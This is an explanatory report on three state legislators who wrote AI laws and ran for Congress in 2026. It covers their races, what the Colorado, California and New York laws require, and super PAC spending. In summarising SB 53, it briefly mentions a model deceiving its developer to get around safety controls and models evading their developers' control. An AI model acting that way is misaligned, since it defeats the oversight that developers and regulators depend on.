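# Authors of State AI Laws in the 2026 US Congressional Races

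## Who were the state AI lawmakers who ran for Congress in 2026?

Three Democratic state legislators who had written well-known laws on artificial intelligence ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California won seats in the general election on November 3. Alex Bores of New York lost his Democratic primary in June. Congress had passed no general AI law when the three helped pass theirs. Groups for and against stricter regulation, some with money from AI companies and their investors, spent millions of dollars across the three races.

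Rutinel, a lawyer and former economist for the US Army Corps of Engineers, entered the Colorado House of Representatives in October 2023 and resigned in September 2026 to focus on his campaign. He was one of the sponsors of the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), a 2024 law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. He ran in Colorado's 8th congressional district and beat Gabe Evans, the one-term Republican incumbent. *Progressive Manny Rutinel projected to win the Democratic primary* (CBS News, 2026) listed the seat as one of a handful of toss-ups in the country. *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (Associated Press, 2026), which declared the result, mentioned his single mother, Yale Law School, the legislature and the Army Corps, but not the AI law.

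Wiener has represented San Francisco in the California State Senate since 2016. He wrote two bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. Wiener won a tight race for California's 11th congressional district, and his opponent conceded the day after the election, as The Information reported in *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. In January he will succeed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

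Bores worked as a data scientist, including some years at the data-analysis company Palantir, before he won a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. In the Assembly, he wrote the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, deals with frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025. By then Bores was running to succeed Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat, in New York's 12th district in Manhattan. He finished second in the primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

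| Candidate | State office | AI law | Role in the law | Seat sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manny Rutinel | Colorado House, 2023–2026 | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), 2024 | One of three prime sponsors | Colorado's 8th | Won in November, unseating a Republican |
| Scott Wiener | California Senate, since 2016 | SB 53, 2025 (and SB 1047, vetoed in 2024) | Author | California's 11th | Won in November |
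| Alex Bores | New York Assembly, since 2023 | RAISE Act, 2025 | Sponsor in the Assembly | New York's 12th | Lost the Democratic primary in June |

### Who counts as a state AI lawmaker

The label "state AI lawmaker" fits a candidate who was a principal sponsor of a broad state AI law and who ran for the US House or Senate in 2026. A broad law covers a whole class of AI systems, or a whole class of decisions that people make with them. Counting every AI-related law would include a great many politicians, because most states have restricted deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and recordings), according to Future Caucus, an organization for young state legislators. California Assembly member Jacqui Irwin wrote a bill to make AI developers disclose their training data, which KQED described in *The Legislature's Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*. That bill is too narrow to qualify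 her.

Campaigning on AI does not put a candidate in this group either. In February, Axios's *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) grouped Bores with Mallory McMorrow, then running for the US Senate in Michigan, and Evan Turnage, who was challenging a Democratic congressman in Mississippi. Abdul El-Sayed, on the November ballot for the Michigan seat, wanted a cabinet-level agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. McMorrow, Turnage and El-Sayed had AI platforms, but none was running as the sponsor of a broad state law.

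Three state AI lawmakers are known to have run for Congress in 2026, but there may have been others. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), a guide to the races published on Election Day, singled out only Rutinel and Wiener for their state AI legislation, and Bores was out of the race by then. But Curi was choosing races to watch, not checking every sponsor in every state. Other states also have AI laws. Texas adopted an AI regulation bill in 2025, and Illinois has rules on AI in employment. Connecticut requires employers who use AI in employment to tell workers and applicants that they are interacting with it, and both Connecticut and Utah require developers to embed data in digital content showing whether AI created it (Fortune, 2026). A sponsor of one of these laws could have run in a race that received little national attention.

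### What "author" means in each state

In California, "author" is the official term for the member who introduces a bill and steers it through both houses, and Wiener was the author of SB 1047 and SB 53 in this sense. New York uses the term "sponsor", and its two chambers usually take up matching bills, each with its own sponsor. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. That is probably why Axios called Bores a co-sponsor while Future Caucus credited him with writing the bill, and both descriptions are fair.

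Rutinel's claim needs more care. In Colorado, one or two "prime sponsors" lead a bill in each chamber, and other members sign on as cosponsors. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the AI bill alone, and the first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists no House sponsors. Two representatives, Brianna Titone and Rutinel, joined later. *Bill Sponsors* (2024), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists these three as primary sponsors, along with six cosponsors. All nine were Democrats. The version that passed also names Titone and Rutinel together at the top, ahead of the one House cosponsor.

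*Colorado's SB24-205*, a 2024 slide deck on the New Mexico Legislature's website, lists Rodriguez and Titone as the act's primary sponsors and omits Rutinel. Rutinel's own press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), names all three, and the official record supports it. Still, the bill began with Rodriguez, and Rutinel joined as one of two House partners in his first legislative session, so "sponsor" describes his role better than "author."

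*Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) credits Wiener with the country's first state AI safety law. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that after the election he described himself as the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation. Colorado's governor had signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, so his claim holds only if "AI regulation" means rules on the safety of frontier models.

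### How the elections worked

Americans elect all 435 voting members of the House and about a third of the Senate every two years. Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term, and voters often use them to punish the president's party. In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers in a large wave against President Donald Trump's Republicans. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One of those districts was Colorado's 8th, according to *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District* (Scripps News, 2026).

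States have different rules for who can vote in the primaries that choose each party's candidates. New York allows only registered members of a party to vote in its primary, so only registered Democrats could vote in Bores's. He ran in New York's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the winner of that primary is all but certain to go to Congress. In Colorado, voters who belong to no party can also vote in the primary of their choice. Rutinel won his Democratic primary there at the end of June and then had to beat a Republican in a district that either party could have won.

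California instead uses a "top-two" primary for Congress. All the candidates appear on one ballot, every voter may choose among them, and the two with the most votes go on to November regardless of party. In a city as heavily Democratic as San Francisco, both can be Democrats. Voters then can't choose by party, and a Democrat can lose even in a landslide year for the party.

### How outside groups spend money

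Federal law limits what a person may give directly to a candidate to $3,500 per election in 2026, and it bars companies from giving to candidates at all. But since court rulings in 2010, super political action committees (super PACs) have been allowed to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies. They may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. When a super PAC buys an advertisement for or against a candidate, the purchase is called an independent expenditure, and the super PAC must report the amount to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance.

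News reports often fail to distinguish a campaign's own money from money that others spend on its behalf. Newsroom America, summarizing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, wrote that Wiener's campaign "received" more than $3 million from Public First Action, a pro-regulation nonprofit that gets much of its funding from the AI company Anthropic. A congressional campaign can't legally accept that much from an outside group. Instead, the group and its super PACs spend such sums on advertising they buy themselves, without the candidate's direction. Public First and its rival Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, together spent more than $50 million through their super PACs in nearly 50 races, by Curi's count.

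### Why the states legislated first

Congress had not passed a general AI law when Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, and it still had not done so by the 2026 election. In September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on consumers' electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate AI, but without a quick way to do it.

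State AI bills face fewer obstacles than federal ones. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in Colorado, California and New York when these laws passed, and the Colorado AI Act needed no Republican sponsor. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, which usually requires support from both parties. Future Caucus cited one firm's count of nearly 1,100 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025, and a law firm's list of 163 state laws, some of which touch AI only indirectly. Much of the resistance came from Democratic governors, including Newsom, Hochul and Colorado's Jared Polis. Fortune reported that Colorado's legislature later weakened its act amid pressure from Polis.

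Congress could preempt all of these laws by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution gives valid federal law priority, and Congress can decide how much state law to displace. It can set a minimum and let states go further, or set one national standard and forbid stricter state rules. Supporters of a single standard say companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents worry that Congress will remove the state rules and replace them with little or nothing.

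That worry was behind the first big fight over the issue. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which failed that summer. A bipartisan group of California legislators had opposed it in a letter that the California Assembly Democratic Caucus published with *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The legislators conceded that a "patchwork" of state rules was undesirable and said they would support federal regulation of high-risk systems, but argued that states had to keep the power to protect their residents until such a law existed. They also suggested that the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and cited *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on sports betting.

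*Murphy* gives them only limited support. The Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to refrain from passing laws, but left Congress free to preempt state law by regulating private companies and individuals. A bare ban on state AI laws is therefore easier to attack in court than a federal statute that sets its own rules for AI developers.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft federal framework that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Wiener opposes broad preemption, arguing that states serve as laboratories for policy. Depending on its wording, a preemption law could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Colorado AI Act. Two sponsors of those laws will be able to vote on such a law in Congress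 from January 2027.

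## What did their laws require, and what became of them?

On election day, November 3, 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three laws that could be enforced. It had applied to developers of frontier models since January. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027, in a version closer to SB 53 than to the bill Bores had got through the Assembly. Colorado's legislature had replaced the Colorado AI Act in May, before the state had enforced any of it, and a court order kept the state from enforcing the replacement too.

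### What the Colorado AI Act covered

The act that Rutinel helped sponsor dealt with "consequential decisions". The signed text, which the Colorado General Assembly published, defines these as decisions that significantly affect whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, a job, financial services such as loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

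An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning that its output helped to make the decision and could change the result. The classification depended on how a business used the software, so even a basic program that ranked résumés was high-risk. A spam filter or a spreadsheet was high-risk only if somebody used it to make a consequential decision.

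Under the act, a "developer" was a company doing business in Colorado that built or substantially modified an AI system, and a "deployer" was one doing business there that used a high-risk system. Many of the companies covered were therefore ordinary employers, landlords and lenders using software they had bought.

The act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the rule without intending to. For example, a hiring program that prefers applicants who live near the office may reject one racial group more often than another, even though it has no data on race. The definition excluded testing a system for bias and using AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase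 diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from any known or foreseeable risk of such discrimination. Most of the act's other duties were ways to show that care. If a company met them, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

### One rejected applicant under the 2024 act

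Suppose a woman in Denver applied for a job at a retailer that had 300 employees and used another company's software to score applications.

Some of the duties applied before the applicant saw the job advertisement. The software company had to give the retailer a summary of the system's training data, its known limitations, an account of its bias testing, and instructions for monitoring it. The retailer had to run a risk-management program in line with a recognized standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any major change to the software. The assessment had to describe the software's purpose, data, performance and any risk of discrimination. The attorney general could demand to see the assessment, but the applicant generally had no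 right to it.

Before deciding on her application, the retailer had to tell her that it was using an AI system, describe the system in plain language and say how to contact the company.

If the retailer then rejected her, it had to give its main reasons and explain how the AI had contributed, how much, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. If the software had misread her résumé and recorded a two-year gap in her work history, she would have had a chance to correct the error and appeal the decision, with a human reviewer "if technically feasible". The act set no deadline for the appeal and did not specify what the reviewer had to consider. The retailer could withhold trade secrets, but it had to tell her that it was withholding something and why.

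The applicant could not sue the retailer for breaking the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it, but she kept any claim she had under ordinary discrimination law. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices, with civil penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, an internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

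A job applicant would have had almost the same rights at a smaller employer. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to notify applicants, give them reasons, and let them make corrections and appeal.

### The governor's reservations and the delay

The House received the bill on May 3, 2024 and passed it 41 to 22 five days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). About half a dozen Democrats joined most Republicans in voting no, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The Consumer Technology Association and some technology companies asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping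 Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

Polis signed the act on May 17, but his letter to legislators mostly listed his worries about it. He asked them to make sure that it "does not hamper development and expansion of new technologies in Colorado" (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill*, 2024). He also objected that the act judged companies by the results of using AI, regardless of their intent. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote that the letter "sounded more like a veto" (Richards, 2024).

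The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, which left legislators more than 20 months to make changes, but they failed to agree on any in their regular 2025 session. Polis called a special session in August, partly to deal with the act. By then he was warning of high costs for businesses and for state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Legislators again failed to reach a compromise, but they passed SB 25B-004, which moved the start to June 30, 2026 and, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* explained, gave them another regular session to work out the substance.

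### The lawsuit

In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act. One of its four constitutional claims was that Colorado would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to alter the training and outputs of its chatbot, Grok.

The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first step in court to limit state AI regulation. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), Colorado's act was the only one that President Trump's 2025 executive order on state AI laws had singled out, which made it an obvious target.

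The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said a company can prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes only by taking race and sex into account, and that the act made matters worse by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The exemption is more vulnerable to this challenge because it treats one purpose more favorably than others. The argument against covering "impact" is harder to make. Colorado's definition covers only *unlawful* impact, and federal employment law has long allowed claims over hiring practices that screen out one group without good reason. A ruling that liability for unintended impact is unconstitutional would therefore affect laws well beyond AI.

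No court has ruled on any of this. Attorney General Phil Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, noting that the legislature might soon change the law. A magistrate judge granted it on April 27, and the case was still open on June 1, according to Gibson (2026) in *xAI v. Weiser*.

### What the 2026 session changed

Four days after the pause, senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. Both chambers had approved the final text by May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14. The final vote was 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Businesses had a strong reason to want a deal because the original act was due to take effect on June 30, and the act's supporters had one because of the lawsuit.

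Rodriguez, who had introduced the 2024 act, led the new bill in the Senate, and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon led it in the House. Rutinel had also sponsored the Colorado AI Act. He was not a prime sponsor of the bill that repealed it, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists him as a cosponsor.

The new law replaces the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output that people use in decisions about individuals. The law covers such a system only if its output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

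The Denver applicant would still get a notice that the retailer uses such a system, though a prominent link on the application page would be enough. The statute plainly requires notice before a decision, although the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told businesses that it no longer did. After a rejection, the retailer would have 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant could then ask for the software's name and the kinds of personal data it used.

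She could also have factual errors corrected, including the false two-year gap, but she could not demand a correction to a score or a prediction. She could ask for human review, but the retailer would have to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Any review must meet a stricter standard than before. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available evidence and have the authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply default to the software's output.

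The larger change is in what companies must do before anyone complains. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, lists the requirements that were removed: the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. These are serious losses for a law about discrimination, because an applicant sees only her own rejection, and a bias against women or older workers usually shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The 2024 act would have made the retailer look for such bias every year.

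The replacement goes further in other respects. It has no exemption for small employers, and it also applies to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In lawsuits under existing discrimination law, developers and deployers share liability according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. But the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. That requirement does not apply to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030.

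In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", and that the bill gives them that without being onerous for business. This aim is narrower than that of the 2024 act, which was to prevent discrimination.

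### What was in force in Colorado on election day

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, apart from a few provisions such as the attorney general's duty to write rules. The clause that repeals the 2024 act appears to have the same date, so on a literal reading the old duties began on June 30 and were in force when Coloradans voted. Lawyers have mostly treated the 2024 act as if it never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) told clients that the act would not take effect, and Zweifel-Keegan called it "never implemented" in late November.

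The distinction hardly mattered to businesses. Weiser was the only official who could enforce the act, and he had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The April court order also kept him from investigating or penalizing violations.

The same order also pauses enforcement of the replacement law. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the pause lasts until the court rules on a request from xAI for an injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the state finishes its rules. Companies also can't be penalized for anything they do in the two weeks after the ruling. The rules are due by January 1, so the new law will probably take effect while enforcement is still paused.

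Those rules were in dispute during the last weeks of the campaign. Weiser's office filed a first draft in August and held a hearing on October 26 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) called this too vague to plan around. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

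### California: SB 1047 and its veto

Wiener's bills address a different danger. A frontier model might help somebody build a biological weapon, or it might cause a disaster while acting with little human control.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power, as well as expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk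 of such harm remained.

Developers would also have had to get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued violators. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. The hardest objection to answer concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. Critics argued that developers could not foresee every alteration, so the threat of liability would push companies to stop sharing their models. Wiener replied that the bill required only reasonable care, that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside a developer's control, and that the big laboratories had already promised to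 do this kind of safety testing. His last point is persuasive about testing but less so about the ban on release, since a company that breaks its own promise does not normally have to answer to an attorney general.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. He said smaller, specialized models could be just as harmful, and a law that ignored them might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The Colorado AI Act, which Polis had signed with misgivings four months earlier, regulated AI roughly on that basis.

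### California: SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favored transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those ideas, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models above it and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, and handle the risks of using those models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models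 that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control.

With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

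Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries that result from theft of a model or loss of control over it. They also include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

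The law protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no ban on release, shutdown requirement or compulsory audit. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a company with a weak framework can comply as long as it describes that framework honestly and follows it. The state gains a public commitment that it can enforce and some warning when things go wrong.

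### New York: the RAISE Act before and after Hochul

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have required them to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This ban was its main similarity to SB 1047.

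New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, in the next session. Hochul made such a deal in December 2025, and the legislature passed the changes early in 2026. She presented the amended law as a common standard with California. It uses much of SB 53's structure, including its revenue threshold, and no longer bans risky releases.

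| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
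| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

New York's law kept a few provisions that California's lacks. Its deadline for reporting most incidents is much shorter, and its penalties for repeat violations are higher. The amendment also creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers. The office can write rules and must report every year. The two laws now require much the same documents, so whether New York's proves stricter will depend a good deal on how the office uses its powers.

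### Regulating uses and regulating developers

Colorado regulates what businesses do with AI, while California and New York regulate the companies that build the most capable models. A small firm's résumé-ranking program falls under Colorado's law but is far below the thresholds in the other two states. A laboratory whose new model could help design a virus has to plan for that risk under California's SB 53, but Colorado's law does not cover it.

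| | Colorado AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Use of AI in important decisions about people | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm it addresses | Discrimination | Catastrophes | Catastrophes |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notice, correction, appeal | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework, incident reports |
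| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| Position on November 3, 2026 | Replaced from January 2027, with no enforcement | In force | Amended, not yet in effect |

The main objection to laws like Colorado's is their cost to a very large number of businesses, most of which know little about how their software works. Crenshaw complained in October that the state had still not published an estimate of what its new rules would cost. Rutinel and the other sponsors of the 2024 act called its requirements "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability" in a press release from Manny for Colorado. Their stronger argument is in the text of the act, which put duties on employers and lenders because they make the decisions, and gave small employers lighter ones. But the sponsors never produced a cost estimate, which might have settled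 the matter, and two years later they voted for a version without the most expensive duties.

Critics of the frontier laws say that they burden developers over disasters that may never happen, and that computing power is a crude way to decide which models are dangerous. Wiener and Bores answered that the laws apply only to a handful of very large companies, which had already promised to do much of what the laws require. This reply works well for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, where most of the burden is writing and publishing documents, but it does not address Newsom's point about small models. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and neither law would require a safety framework for it.

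## Who spent money for and against them?

Two rival networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, supplied most of the AI-related money in the three races. Most of that money went into one Democratic primary, where the Public First network spent about $15 million to support Bores and the Leading the Future network spent about $8 million to defeat him. Groups that favor regulation also supported Wiener and Rutinel, but with much less money, and the Leading the Future network spent nothing against either.

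### The Leading the Future network

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to groups active in AI politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman planned a second $25 million gift but withdrew it, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

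The network wants Congress to pass one national AI law that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission, while Leading the Future itself raises money and passes it on. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which advertises about policy instead of candidates.

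In April 2026 the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It spent $36.0 million for and against candidates for Congress through November 11, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a web page that compiles Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the rest probably went to Build American AI's issue advertising, which does not count as independent expenditures, and the announced sum may have included pledges that were never paid.

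### The Public First network

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First later in 2025 to support candidates who want to regulate AI, according to a CNN story that KION carried. The group centers on Public First Action, a nonprofit that may take part in politics and does not have to name its donors. It also has a super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. A third committee, Public First PAC, is bipartisan but reported no spending of its own on candidates.

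Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and, by Gage's count, $40 million in all. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by then, so three-quarters of the money came from other donors, not all of whom the public can identify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

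Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's money on elections. This condition may have little effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

Public First also supports federal regulation, but it wants state laws to stay in force until federal rules are strong enough without them, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The two networks therefore disagree most sharply about preemption.

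### Smaller groups on the pro-regulation side

Chris Larsen, a billionaire who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, is the only funder of the super PAC You Can Push Back. It spent nearly $2 million to support Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and $977,000 to support Rutinel in the Colorado primary.

Dream NYC, another ally of Public First in New York, got its money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Some OpenAI employees and the company's president therefore funded opposite sides of the dispute over regulation.

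Guardrails Alliance gets its money from tech workers and two teachers' organizations, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It had raised $11.7 million by October. The group wants to make AI companies' money so unpopular that candidates refuse it. It joined the New York race late to draw attention to the corporate money there, according to AIChief. In the general election, it opposed several Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Some Democrats objected that this strategy could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

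### AI money in each race

The table covers groups that focus mainly on AI policy. PaidForPolitics is the source for the two networks' New York figures and for the absence of opposing money in the other races. The California figure comes from *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026), and the Colorado figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

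| Candidate | Spending that helped the candidate | Spending against the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $15.0 million from the Public First network; nearly $2 million from You Can Push Back | $8.2 million from the Leading the Future network |
| Scott Wiener | About $3 million from the Public First network, according to press reports in October | None from the Leading the Future network |
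| Manny Rutinel | $600,000 from the Public First network, spent against his Republican opponent; $977,000 from You Can Push Back | None from the Leading the Future network |

The Leading the Future network reported spending $8.2 million against candidates nationwide through November 11, all of it against Bores. The super PACs' post-election reports were due on December 3 and could change the totals slightly.

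The table's figures for Bores leave out Dream NYC and other small groups. According to AIChief, the AI policy publication Transformer counted $19.4 million from all the groups supporting him. An NPR report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026) put AI and tech groups' spending on both sides of the race at more than $29 million.

The Wiener figure is the least certain. It comes from *Punchbowl News*, a Washington publication, which reported that Public First Action had put "another" $3 million behind him. The word "another" suggests earlier spending, so the true total may be higher. The filings are consistent with a sum of this size. Jobs and Democracy reported spending $18.9 million, including $15.0 million for Bores, which left about $3.9 million for all other races combined.

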